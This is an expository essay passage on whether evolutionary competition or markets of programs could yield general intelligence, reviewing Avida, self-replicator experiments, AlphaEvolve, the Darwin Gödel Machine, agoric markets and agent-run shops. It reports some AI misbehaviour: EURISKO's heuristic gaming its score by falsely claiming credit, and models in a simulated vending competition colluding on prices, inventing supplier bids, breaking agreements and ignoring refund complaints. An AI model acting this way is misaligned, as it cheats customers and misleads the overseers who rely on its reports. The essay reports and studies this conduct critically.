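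Not every step has to be an improvement. In one population, a mutation disabled the NAND operation and cut the program's fitness by more than half. The next mutation in that line produced EQU, which disappeared when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, so the harmful mutation had been necessary. None of the simpler operations was essential on its own, and the 23 successful populations took between 51 and 721 mutational steps to reach EQU. This is encouraging for anyone who shares Yampolskiy's worry that no path of small improvements leads from simple programs to intelligent ones. Evolution can get past harmful mutations and unrewarded steps, provided that most of the path is rewarded.

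Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler operations. They answered that evolutionary theory requires complex features to build on simpler ones that were also useful. That is a good answer about biology, but in Avida people knew the goal and could work out which simpler operations led towards it. Nobody has a similar list for general intelligence, and EQU is a very modest goal, since the researchers wrote a program for it in 19 instructions.

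### Self-replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both started with a self-copying program that people had written. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether such programs could arise from random code alone.

In one experiment, researchers filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result as one program and separated the halves again. While running, either program could overwrite itself or its partner. There was no fitness function. In 40% of 1,000 runs, a self-copying program took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

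Self-replicators emerged about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation. They emerged in only three of 1,000 runs that stopped after 128 rounds, which suggests that they were rarely present from the start. The researchers concluded that self-replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, however, none appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest self-replicator the researchers could write by hand in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, so such programs may be too rare to arise there by chance.

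Two years later, some of the same researchers corrected this conclusion. The original experiment could detect a replicator only after it had taken over. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) used a test that recognises a replicator as soon as it appears, and compared the soup with a simple baseline of generating random programs and checking each one.

| Method | Programs tested, on average, before the first self-replicator |
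|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup tends to write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 treated as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so a copying program has to write exactly 64 bytes from where it reads.

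Interaction was therefore about six times faster than sampling with no knowledge of the language. But a person who knew only that working programs contain plenty of instructions could do about eleven times better than the soup, and the adjustment for the value 64 raised this to more than fifty times. Interaction did help replicators take over the soup. When the researchers blocked programs from combining pieces of code in complicated ways, replicators still appeared but no longer spread.

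This is a problem for the strict version, which requires competition to do more than spread existing abilities. In these experiments, competition spread the winner well but was mediocre at finding it. Knierim and colleagues still think that natural evolution gains a great deal from recombination, in which organisms exchange pieces of genetic code, but they don't think the soup is a good model of it. They describe finding a good model as an open problem.

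### Why does it level off?

Evolution on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years, and artificial life researchers have long tried to reproduce this open-ended evolution in software. One difficulty is measuring it, because each obvious measure can rise without any increase in ability.

The simplest way to measure what evolution has produced is to count the different kinds of program. One run of Tierra produced programs of 1,180 different lengths, but a program can differ in length from its parent and do nothing new. Code length is no better a measure, since programs grew to more than 23,000 instructions in one run where Ray gave large programs extra processor time. His later measure, the number of cell types, is closer to what matters, but a person still has to judge whether a difference between two cells is important.

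Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a measure based on information theory, which they call high-order entropy. For a string of *n* bytes it is

*H* − *K* / *n*.

*H* is the average information per byte, based only on how often each value occurs. *K* is the length of the shortest description of the whole string, in bits per byte, estimated by compressing it. Random bytes have an *H* of about 8 bits and don't compress, so *H* − *K* is about 8 − 8 = 0. If a memory contains thousands of copies of one 64-byte program in which every byte is different, *H* is 6 bits, but the memory compresses to almost nothing, so *H* − *K* is close to 6. The measure is therefore very good at detecting that a replicator has taken over, but it can be high even when the memory is full of identical programs that only copy themselves.

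Other researchers compare an evolving population with a control in which the computer picks programs to copy at random. A new feature counts as adaptive only if it lasts longer than features do in the control. This filters out novelty due to chance, though an adaptive feature may still be just another way to save a few instructions. The most relevant measure for human-level AI is the range of tasks that programs can perform. In Avida, that range rose from zero to nine, which was every task available.

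That points to the simplest explanation for the levelling off, which is that programs run out of useful new things to do in their environment. In Avida, a program that performs all nine operations can gain only by performing them more efficiently. In Tierra, the environment consists of memory, processor time and other programs. Those programs change, which is why the arms race with the parasites lasted as long as it did, but they all compete for the same two resources.

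A second explanation is that software lacks the major transitions, in which individuals that used to reproduce separately, such as single cells, become parts of a larger individual. After each transition, selection can act on a new kind of individual. Ray tried to get past this obstacle with Network Tierra, but he built the many-celled organism himself and asked only whether it would become more specialised. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether such a transition can happen unaided.

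Copying errors also limit how complex a program can become. If one instruction in 1,000 is copied incorrectly, a program of 80 instructions makes a perfect copy with probability 0.999^80, or 92%. For a program of 1,400 instructions, the probability is 25%. Two of Ray's populations died out soon after their programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, and he suspected that hardly any of these programs could still reproduce accurately. A researcher can lower the error rate as programs grow, but new variants then appear more slowly.

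Finally, the experiments may have been too small. Tierra usually held a few hundred programs, and even its longest run used a tiny fraction of the computing needed to rerun natural evolution. But Ray wrote that enlarging the original experiment would "certainly not" allow it to escape stasis, and later experiments give him some support. His longest run, of 2.86 billion instructions, would have taken about two days on the larger computers he used, while one of the 2024 experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues executed about 3 billion simple instructions per second. Replicators emerged in that experiment after about a minute and kept changing, but they tended to remain broadly similar.

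These explanations are compatible, and nobody has shown which matters most. If the main obstacle is size, cheaper computing will eventually remove it. More computing won't be enough if the main obstacle is the environment, because someone has to create a world where new and harder tasks keep appearing.

### Letting a language model propose the changes

A language model trained on code can replace random changes with changes a programmer might try. *Evolution through Large Models* (2023) used models this way, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls such models "intelligent mutation operators". FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system described in *Nature* in January 2024, applied the idea to mathematics by searching through programs that a language model had written. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, appeared in 2025.

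An AlphaEvolve user supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system then picks programs from its database and uses language models to modify them. It runs the evaluator on the results and returns only the best correct programs to the database. To keep the programs varied, it can maintain separate populations or save the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

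*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as a generator that "mutates" programs, and the evaluator as the fitness function. The user typically provides the evaluator, which can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. These experts were doing much the same as Lenski's team, which had to choose a ladder of rewards for EQU, but for harder problems.

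The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies evolution to agents that write software. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

1. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with one that people wrote. Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, such as the tools it uses to edit files.
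2. It selects parents from the archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few offspring.
3. Each parent modifies a copy of its own code, for example by adding a better editing tool.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the others.

The starting agent solved 20% of the tested problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public software projects, and the best evolved agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model inside the agents did not change, so the improvement all came from the code around it.

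Agents with lower scores can be useful in a similar way to the harmful mutation in Avida, because a change that doesn't help at first may make a later one possible. But the system cannot modify its rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, and *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) leaves changing them to future work.

Later systems have loosened some of these limits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, judges an agent by its whole family of descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40% of the problems and its offspring solve 39% and 41%, while agent B solves 35% and its offspring solve 44% and 48%. Selecting agents by their own scores would favour A, even though B produces better offspring. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, also lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls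 the result "fully open-ended" and reports gains across several domains. No one could claim as much for Tierra, but being able to edit every part of a procedure does not guarantee that the improvements will continue indefinitely.

### Where does the novelty come from?

In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a trained model proposes variations, which are scored on a test that people chose, and a fixed program decides which ones to copy. The model had already learned programming from code that people wrote, not from competition among the agents, and the agents don't compete for customers or computing power. Success with these methods therefore supports the tool version of the claim but not the strict version.

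The best reply is that evolution may still supply the novelty. A language model with one attempt at a problem tends to give a familiar answer. If the system saves the best of many attempts and asks the model to modify them, small changes can accumulate until the program resembles nothing in the model's training data. On this view, the model only makes each change more likely to work, and selection determines what the program becomes.

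There is some evidence that the evolutionary search contributes to the results, in addition to the language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine did clearly worse when its developers removed the archive and always continued from the latest agent, although the language model was the same. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, and its developers report a good balance of quality and cost with openly available models. If a cheaper model can do as well with a good evolutionary search, the search is presumably contributing something, but the two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show how much.

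A better test would give the same language model the same number of attempts, with well-chosen instructions but no selection, and compare the best results. The self-replicator experiments show why this comparison is needed. The soup seemed especially good at discovering replicators until Knierim and colleagues compared it with carefully tuned random sampling.

Passing this test would show that evolution can find new solutions to problems that people set and score, with some of the scoring taking experts months of work. The strict version also requires that competition among the agents supply the problems and rewards, and that those rewards keep leading towards general ability without anyone adjusting them.

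## How could a market of competing programs become intelligent?

In the Avida experiments, researchers chose which simple operations to reward on the way to a harder one. In a market, researchers don't have to make that choice, because customers and other programs decide what to pay for. *Comparative Ecology* gives Miller and Drexler's reasons for preferring markets to other kinds of competition, and a companion paper, *Markets and Computation* (1988), describes how a market of programs would work.

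Mark Miller and Eric Drexler called their proposal an "agoric" system, after *agora*, the Greek word for a marketplace. Each program owns its data, and other programs can't read or change that data without its permission. The machines' owners charge for memory and processor time. A program passes these costs on to whoever uses its services and can add a royalty, so the final user pays all these charges.

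Prices help programs share machines without a central planner. In one of Miller and Drexler's examples, a theorem prover and a simulation of flowing liquid compete for the faster of two computers. The theorem prover has higher priority but runs almost as well on the slower machine, while the simulation badly needs a special processor that only the faster one has. A priority-based scheduler gives the faster machine to the theorem prover. In a market, the simulation bids a lot for the faster machine and almost nothing for the slower one, so the slower one becomes cheap enough that the theorem prover takes it.

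An agoric system becomes a direct market when profitable programs can also multiply. In an ordinary economy, a good business method earns money for the firm that uses it, but the method cannot use that money to copy itself. Other firms imitate it, usually badly. In a direct market, the method is part of the program, so the program's copies inherit it. A program that creates other programs gets a share of their later earnings, so finding better ways to invent is also profitable.

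### Parasites and how to bankrupt them

Miller and Drexler did not want to copy nature too closely. Animals get food mostly by eating other organisms, so predators evolve better teeth and prey evolve better armor. Trees put much of their energy into trunks, only to reach light that their neighbours would otherwise take. Similarly, programs in Tierra evolved into parasites that used their hosts' copying routines.

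A computer can enforce property rights by making theft impossible, whereas human laws can only punish thieves. A program can then get what it needs only by offering something that the owner values more. Miller and Drexler concluded that programs in such a market would compete mostly to be useful to somebody.

Their main example of what goes wrong without such rules was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some were about subjects such as war games and chip design, and others created and judged new heuristics. Each heuristic had a score for "interestingness", which determined its share of the computing. During one run, a heuristic reached the highest possible score by listing itself as a creator of whatever heuristics the others had judged interesting, though it had contributed nothing to them.

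Lenat dealt with such parasites by adjusting the heuristics by hand and protecting some of the judges from change, but the protected part could then no longer improve. Miller and Drexler proposed a simpler remedy, a currency that no program can create. If two useless heuristics pay each other 10 units every round and each spends 1 unit on processing, the pair loses 2 units a round and eventually runs out of money. It can survive only with money from outside, and outsiders presumably pay for something useful to them, so no one has to define what "interesting" means.

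### How does a price assign credit?

Most worthwhile tasks take many steps, and the reward comes only at the end. In 1961 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky asked how a program that wins at chess after a million decisions should divide the credit among them. Giving each decision a millionth of the credit would make learning far too slow.

John Holland, who pioneered genetic algorithms, proposed an answer in the 1980s called the bucket brigade. His system contained many simple rules, each with a condition and a message. Rules whose conditions matched the current situation made bids. The highest bidders posted their messages and paid their bids to the rules that had been active one step earlier. When a reward arrived from outside, the rules active at that moment collected it. Over many rounds, money moved backwards along the chain to the rules that had made success possible.

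Holland's system could create money out of nothing, which allowed inflation. Jürgen Schmidhuber fixed this in 1987 by requiring payments to conserve money. In the 1990s Eric Baum added strict property rights in a system he named the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. In this system, one agent at a time owns the right to act. It performs its action, keeps any reward and sells the right to the highest bidder.

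Suppose a finished task pays 10. Agent A buys control for 5 and completes the first step. Agent B then buys control from A for 8, finishes the task and collects the 10. In another round, a useless agent C outbids B by offering 9, changes nothing, and resells control to B for 8.

| Round | Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | A | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| | B | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| With C | A | 5 | 9 | 4 |
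| | C | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| | B | 8 | 10 | 2 |

If C started with 20 units, it is bankrupt after 20 such rounds. Nobody had to notice that C was useless.

An agent's profit on each step is

reward + price received from the next agent − price paid.

If other agents can do B's job, they will offer 8.50 for control, then 9, until hardly any profit remains. At that point the price of a half-finished task equals what an agent can get by finishing it, or more generally

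price now = reward now + price at the next step.

This is a simple form of the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) uses to work out the value of a situation from the values of the situations it leads to. So competition can teach agents the value of intermediate steps, even though no customer pays for those steps directly.

However, A earns 3 only because B can already finish the task. Until some agent can do that, none will pay A for a half-finished one. The Avida populations had the same problem when only the hardest operation earned a reward. Miller and Drexler expected investors to help by funding work that doesn't earn anything yet. That could work, but an investor would already need a good deal of intelligence to recognise a promising failure.

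### What have such markets learned?

The Hayek machine is close to a small direct market, because its agents also reproduce. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001) rebuilt a later version for *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. In this version, an agent can have children once its wealth passes 1,000. It gives each child some starting money and receives a share of the child's profits. The child's rule is random, a copy of the parent's, or a mutated copy. Agents pay tax on the computing time they use, and the system deletes those that have been inactive for about 100 rounds.

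Baum's machine learned to solve complex problems in "blocks world", a standard test in which a program rearranges stacks of blocks. Baum and his colleague Igor Durdanovic reported five rules that together could copy a tower of coloured blocks of any height. When Kwee and colleagues put these five rules into their own version by hand, it built towers of 20 blocks within 800 rounds and 30 within 1,000. But when it had to find the rules itself, it typically stopped improving at five blocks.

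Even letting the five agents have unmutated children slowed the system, probably because newcomers always won the auctions and disrupted a solution that already worked. The rebuilt version differed from the original in several ways, such as allowing each agent only one rule, so its failure does not refute Baum and Durdanovic's result. But Kwee and colleagues found the machine hard to reproduce and wrote that keeping it stable "still seems to remain an art".

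They had more success with a small maze containing two places that looked identical but required opposite moves. An agent could choose correctly only if something recorded which side the journey had started from. The researchers added one bit of memory, and after about 1,000 rounds the market had learned to use it. The population grew to 1,000 or more agents before shrinking to eight. Some of the survivors only set the memory bit, which brought no reward by itself. They earned their money from the agents that acted after them, as A does in the example above.

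These systems came with no proof that selfish bidding would lead to the best overall behaviour. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) supplied one for the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it gains nothing by bidding more or less than the true value. Chang and colleagues proved that if every agent bids the true long-term value of its action, none can gain by bidding differently, and the agents together follow the best possible policy.

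That arrangement is an equilibrium, but there can be others. Suppose control is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, and they bid 100 and 0. The first agent wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by paying 100, so neither has a reason to change its bid, and the worse agent stays in control. A bubble can also form if the seller receives the full winning bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest, because the difference is new money. Chang and colleagues reduced both problems by giving every agent at least one clone, so that the top two bids are nearly equal. In a task of moving along a line of six positions to a reward at the far end, markets without clones failed to learn the best policy, while the best version with clones learned it fastest.

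In a harder test, the market had to straighten distorted images of handwritten digits so that an existing program could recognise them. It scored an average of 0.933 out of 1. In another test, agents chose among skills for opening a door and reaching one of two goals. When the researchers switched the reward to the other goal, the market adapted faster than a single controller choosing among the same skills. But the researchers supplied the image operations and had trained the door and goal skills beforehand. The agents learned only what to bid, using a gradient-based method, and none of them reproduced. The experiments produced good results on coordination, but they didn't test whether a market can produce new abilities.

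More recent work has mostly kept this division of labour. *Economy of Minds* (2026) keeps Baum's auctions and backward payments but replaces his simple rules with agents that use models to decide when to bid and what to do. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) applies auctions to news and mathematics tasks, with agents that normally share one unchanging language model. It also reports that agents learn to bid too little, because the training method compares each profit with the agent's recent average. As competition reduces profits, even a successful higher bid earns less than that average. Learning agents may therefore never reach an equilibrium, even if one exists.

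### Does good coordination lead to general intelligence?

A market could coordinate programs perfectly and still not reward a generally intelligent one. Suppose a job has three steps. Three specialists each spend 1 unit on computing, and each sale adds 0.2 for negotiation and checking, so the job costs 3.6 in total. A general program that can do the whole job needs a bigger model and spends 5, plus 0.2 for a single sale, so customers will choose the specialists. The general program becomes cheaper only if each sale costs more than 1 unit. Selection removed the faulty sensors in Network Tierra for a similar reason.

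General ability would be worth more where tasks change faster than specialists can adapt, or where someone must choose which specialists to hire. A direct market might therefore produce a few general programs that manage many specialized ones. But a managing program could be very profitable by choosing the right programs for ten thousand common jobs, even if it couldn't do anything unfamiliar.

Deception is another way to profit without becoming more useful. Suppose the useless agent C buys the half-finished task for 9 and falsely marks it as finished. An unwary agent D pays 9.50 for it, discovers the fraud and resells it to B for 8. C has gained 0.50 and D has lost 1.50, even though the total amount of currency never changed.

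Miller and Drexler accepted that simple rules could not abolish fraud, because enforcing them would require understanding every promise a program might make. They expected wary buyers to drive out cheats, and drew on a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or cheat one another. In his simulations of how the programs' numbers would change, cheats flourished while there were plenty of trusting victims, then declined as the victims disappeared. A strategy called Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, did best. But it works only if a program is likely to meet its opponent again and can tell when that opponent has cheated, which buyers of complicated software often cannot do.

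Fraud might help, because as some programs got better at deceiving, others would need to get better at detecting deception, which could favour sophisticated programs on both sides. But the arms race in Tierra eventually stopped, and nobody has shown that one between buyers and sellers would lead to general reasoning.

Trading programs can also profit from speed. If two programs detect the same opportunity, the one that reacts a microsecond sooner can take all of it, so selection may favour programs that do less processing before they trade. Brin nevertheless considered high-frequency trading a more likely source of dangerous, unplanned AI than military systems, because generals want to be able to switch their systems off. He claimed that Wall Street firms had spent more on this kind of AI than all the top universities combined spent on AI research. The firms also work in secret, without outside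 scientists to catch mistakes, and he called the ethos of their programs "parasitical, predatory, amoral".

His worry about motives and secrecy is reasonable. If a market did produce a capable program, nothing in the process would make it kind. But he gives no evidence that trading has made programs generally intelligent, and people design the programs, as they do in Tyler's stock-market scenario.

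### Is bankruptcy too slow a teacher?

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern calls a competitive market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". The market compares offers, but somebody has to think of them first. Firms do most of their thinking internally, where managers plan and give orders without holding auctions.

Gwern's second point is that a firm learns little from its own survival. A company makes millions or billions of decisions, but whether it goes bankrupt provides only one bit of information about all of them. If it fails, the cause might have been a bad accountant, too little research or a war on another continent.

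A rough calculation shows how serious this is for a direct market. If programs trade for a month and only the best one in a thousand is copied, each month of selection provides about 10 bits of information, since 2^10 is 1,024. At that rate, setting a billion yes-or-no features of a program would take about 100 million months, or 8 million years. Programs that exchange pieces of code could go faster, and many features may not matter, but the gap is very large.

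Experiments with games also suggest that programs learn faster when they use more than a final score. One evolutionary method plays Atari games with thousands of slightly different neural networks and judges each only by its final score. According to *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, even crude methods that trace the score back to the network's decisions need only a third to a tenth as much play. In a simple balancing task, a method that also learns how the environment works can succeed after 10 attempts, while standard methods may struggle after 10,000. But this method needs too much computing power to be practical for much harder problems.

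Gwern argues that companies hardly evolve because they cannot copy themselves accurately, the defect that Miller and Drexler wanted to remove. This part of his argument doesn't apply to software, because a program can copy itself perfectly. The slow progress of human companies is therefore weak evidence about a direct market, though the shortage of information remains.

Prices inside a market can relieve some of that shortage. An agent in a Hayek machine learns from every sale and doesn't have to wait for bankruptcy. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) extends this to markets with many goods. If one more unit of iron lets an agent make two more units of steel, and steel sells for 4, the agent should offer up to 8 for the iron. Repeating this calculation from the final customer back to the raw materials gives every good a price. This is the chain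 rule, which gradient descent also uses to trace errors back through a neural network. But each agent needs information about how its output depends on its inputs, which a blindly mutated program usually lacks.

Finer trading also adds overhead. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler pointed out that the work of accounting and negotiation can outweigh the benefits when transactions are small. They expected small programs to combine into "firms" that trade with outsiders but use simpler rules internally. The steps inside each firm would then have no market prices, so something else would have to assign credit among them.

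Gwern instead suggests combining a slow outer process with a fast inner one. In a 2018 DeepMind project, 30 agents learned to play capture the flag in a version of the shooting game Quake. Each agent learned quickly from points scored during matches. Between matches, the system replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, based on match wins. An agent that was good at collecting points but bad at winning would eventually be replaced. In such systems, most of the skill comes from learning, while selection corrects agents that pursue the wrong goal. This approach fits the tool version of the claim much better than the strict one.

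### Can the whole be more intelligent than its members?

Miller and Drexler argued that human society is the most intelligent system known, because people with different skills, guided by prices, can do things that no individual could, such as building the computer industry. This was their reply to the complaint that markets don't think. They thought that, just as nobody judges a person's intelligence by their intestines, it was unfair to judge society's by committees and crowds, which often behave foolishly.

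This is a good reason not to demand that any single program be intelligent. A brain also consists of cells that understand nothing. But people can already reason and invent, so the success of human society doesn't show that a market of simple programs can become intelligent. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh cite experiments on markets of "zero-intelligence" traders, which can behave intelligently as a group. A well-known one measured how efficiently such markets distributed goods, which is again a test of coordination.

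Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that a market of very simple agents can in principle do whatever a standard neural network does. They treat each layer of the network as an agent that buys the previous layer's output, transforms it and sells the result. Only agents with the right settings have any money, so only they can act.

The proof assumes that the right agents are already rich. Finding them by trade alone would mean trying candidates and seeing which ones made a profit. A small layer with 100 adjustable numbers, each with ten possible values, has 10^100 candidates. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that blindly trying large classes of agents is inefficient compared with following gradients. One remedy they propose is to let each agent learn by gradient descent while it trades. That might work well, but much of the agents' ability would come from training rather than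 competition.

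## Are today's online agents evolving towards greater ability?

Many software agents built on language models now work online, and some handle money. Whether they are evolving depends on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, their offspring inherit the differences, and the differences affect how many offspring each individual leaves. The strict version of the claim also requires that success in competition determine how many copies of an agent run, and that improvements keep accumulating.

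Such an agent has four parts that a copy could inherit. The weights are the numbers that gradient descent sets during training, and they hold nearly all of the agent's knowledge and skill. The instructions are a text, often called a system prompt, that describes the agent's job. The memory is a record of earlier events, and the tools are programs such as a web browser. An agent's work normally changes only its memory. People usually make any changes to the instructions and tools, and the weights stay the same however much the agent earns or loses.

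### Agents that run shops

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the first trial, which lasted about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers but lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" to run a vending business.

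The shop did much better in a second phase, when weeks with a loss largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's report (2025). Engineers had replaced the model with newer ones, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. They had also given Claudius a web browser, shown it what each item had cost, and instructed it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

Another change added a second agent, "Seymour Cash", to manage Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable in spite of its manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A population of agents with identical weights may therefore have less useful variety than its size suggests.

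People made all of these improvements, and profit did not determine the number of shops. Anthropic opened branches in New York and London because employees there felt left out, while the business still could not reliably make money on its most popular items. People also stacked the shelves and rescued the agents from mistakes, such as proposing an onion contract that a 1958 American law prohibits.

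Simulated shops make it easier to compare models. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine and found that the agents' performance often deteriorated over long periods, although each task was simple. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. A model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6.

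In a summer 2026 test, Andon Labs also had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines and let them email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

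These results show that current models can make money in a simulated business, and that some of the profit comes from cheating. They don't show that the competition improved the models, because developers had trained them beforehand and the winner's balance wasn't spent on making copies of it. *AutoVend* (2026) lists five other benchmarks in which agents run shops, and these also score agents mainly on financial performance. Such benchmarks make commercial skill easier to measure, but an experiment on evolution also needs agents that reproduce.

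### What happens when bankrupt agents are replaced?

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues ran such an experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it and picked one of the five most profitable survivors as a parent. Claude then rewrote the parent's instructions "with variation" for a new agent.

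In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they lost nothing for mistakes but paid one unit for each output token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. A third version had no money, and each round the researchers randomly chose two agents to remove and others to copy. They ran each version ten times.

| Rule | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
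|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal and copying | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

With fines, an agent that is right with probability *p* gains on average

100 − 500 × (1 − *p*)

units per round, so it makes a profit only if *p* is above 0.8. The first agents were right 37% of the time and lost about 215 units a round, enough to bankrupt them in the fifth. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent had to use fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit. The quickest way to do that was to stop working through the problem. Some surviving instructions told the agent that "silence is mandatory".

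All three of Lewontin's conditions held in the two markets. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened when copying was random. Accuracy still rose to 67% with random copying. That rise could be chance, or Claude may have tended to write more careful instructions whenever it rewrote them. Selection is a good explanation for the difference between 67% and 94%, but perhaps not for the whole rise from 37%.

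Claude could already solve most of these arithmetic problems if it worked step by step. Selection picked out instructions that made it do so, which did not make the agents better at arithmetic in the sense that matters for human-level AI. After that, they had little room to improve on this task.

The fall to 10% is a bigger problem for the strict version. Although the agents weren't rewarded for wrong answers, selecting for low token use also reduced accuracy, because the two were strongly correlated (0.82 across 1,751 agents). The agents lost an ability that worked, whereas the sensors that disappeared from Network Tierra were faulty. Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real AI systems have to limit their token use, and that in some fields nobody checks the answers. A market with those conditions could make agents less able.

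This was still not a direct market, because the agents never traded with one another and researchers wrote the payment rule. The researchers also gave every new agent its 1,000 units, so parents did not fund their offspring from their profits. With token charges, the average agent was still losing about 60 units a round at the end, and the population would have died out without this subsidy.

Selection can also act through users. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 people who each chose a model and a general attitude for their assistant. A user compared results with a random other user and copied that person's choices with probability

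1 / (1 + e^−*d*),

where *d* is how much better the other user did. The chance is 50% if they did equally well and 73% if *d* is 1. Occasionally a user switched at random to another model or attitude on the list. The population eventually fluctuated around a stable mixture. Imitation made some of the existing assistants more common, but it couldn't add a better model to the list.

In some simulations, agents have offspring in a more literal sense. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), a child's attributes are an average of its parents' with random changes, but the same pretrained model makes every agent's decisions. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that agents in a simulated world reproduced without instructions to do so, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. The study takes this as a sign of "intrinsic reproductive drives".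 A simpler explanation is that the model had learned from human writing what living things do in such a world. The agents' simulated energy did not pay for the real computing, and a growing population made the bill so high that the researchers tested reproduction with only one small model, GPT-4o-mini.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

Spore.fun, an experiment begun in December 2024, came closer to a direct market. Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network, a company that rents out secure computing, built agents that each issue a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly to speculate. The agent promotes its coin on the social network X and uses the proceeds to rent computing. If the coin reaches a total value of $500,000, the agent may reproduce. If the coin doesn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent is supposed to delete itself. Offspring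 inherit a file of settings, such as how often to post, with random changes.

Phala advertises that the agents "evolve without human intervention" and that this fosters the development of artificial general intelligence. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) give a more independent account, based on blockchain records, 17,214 posts by the original agent and two interviews with the developers. They found that agents did issue coins, fund themselves and reproduce as designed, but that evolution lasted only five generations. The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations numbered six, four and one, according to the project's own wiki. Agents in successive generations therefore averaged 2, 3, 0.67 and 0.25 offspring. By May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

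The agents needed a good deal of human help. Traders known as snipers wiped out an early generation by buying new coins the moment they appeared. The developers rewrote the launch procedure, then rewrote it again when the new version annoyed ordinary buyers. Hu and Rong compare this arms race with the one in Tierra, but Tierra's defences came from mutation and selection, not from programmers. The developers could also switch off any agent. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) adds that people who owned a parent's coins could vote on the characteristics of its offspring.

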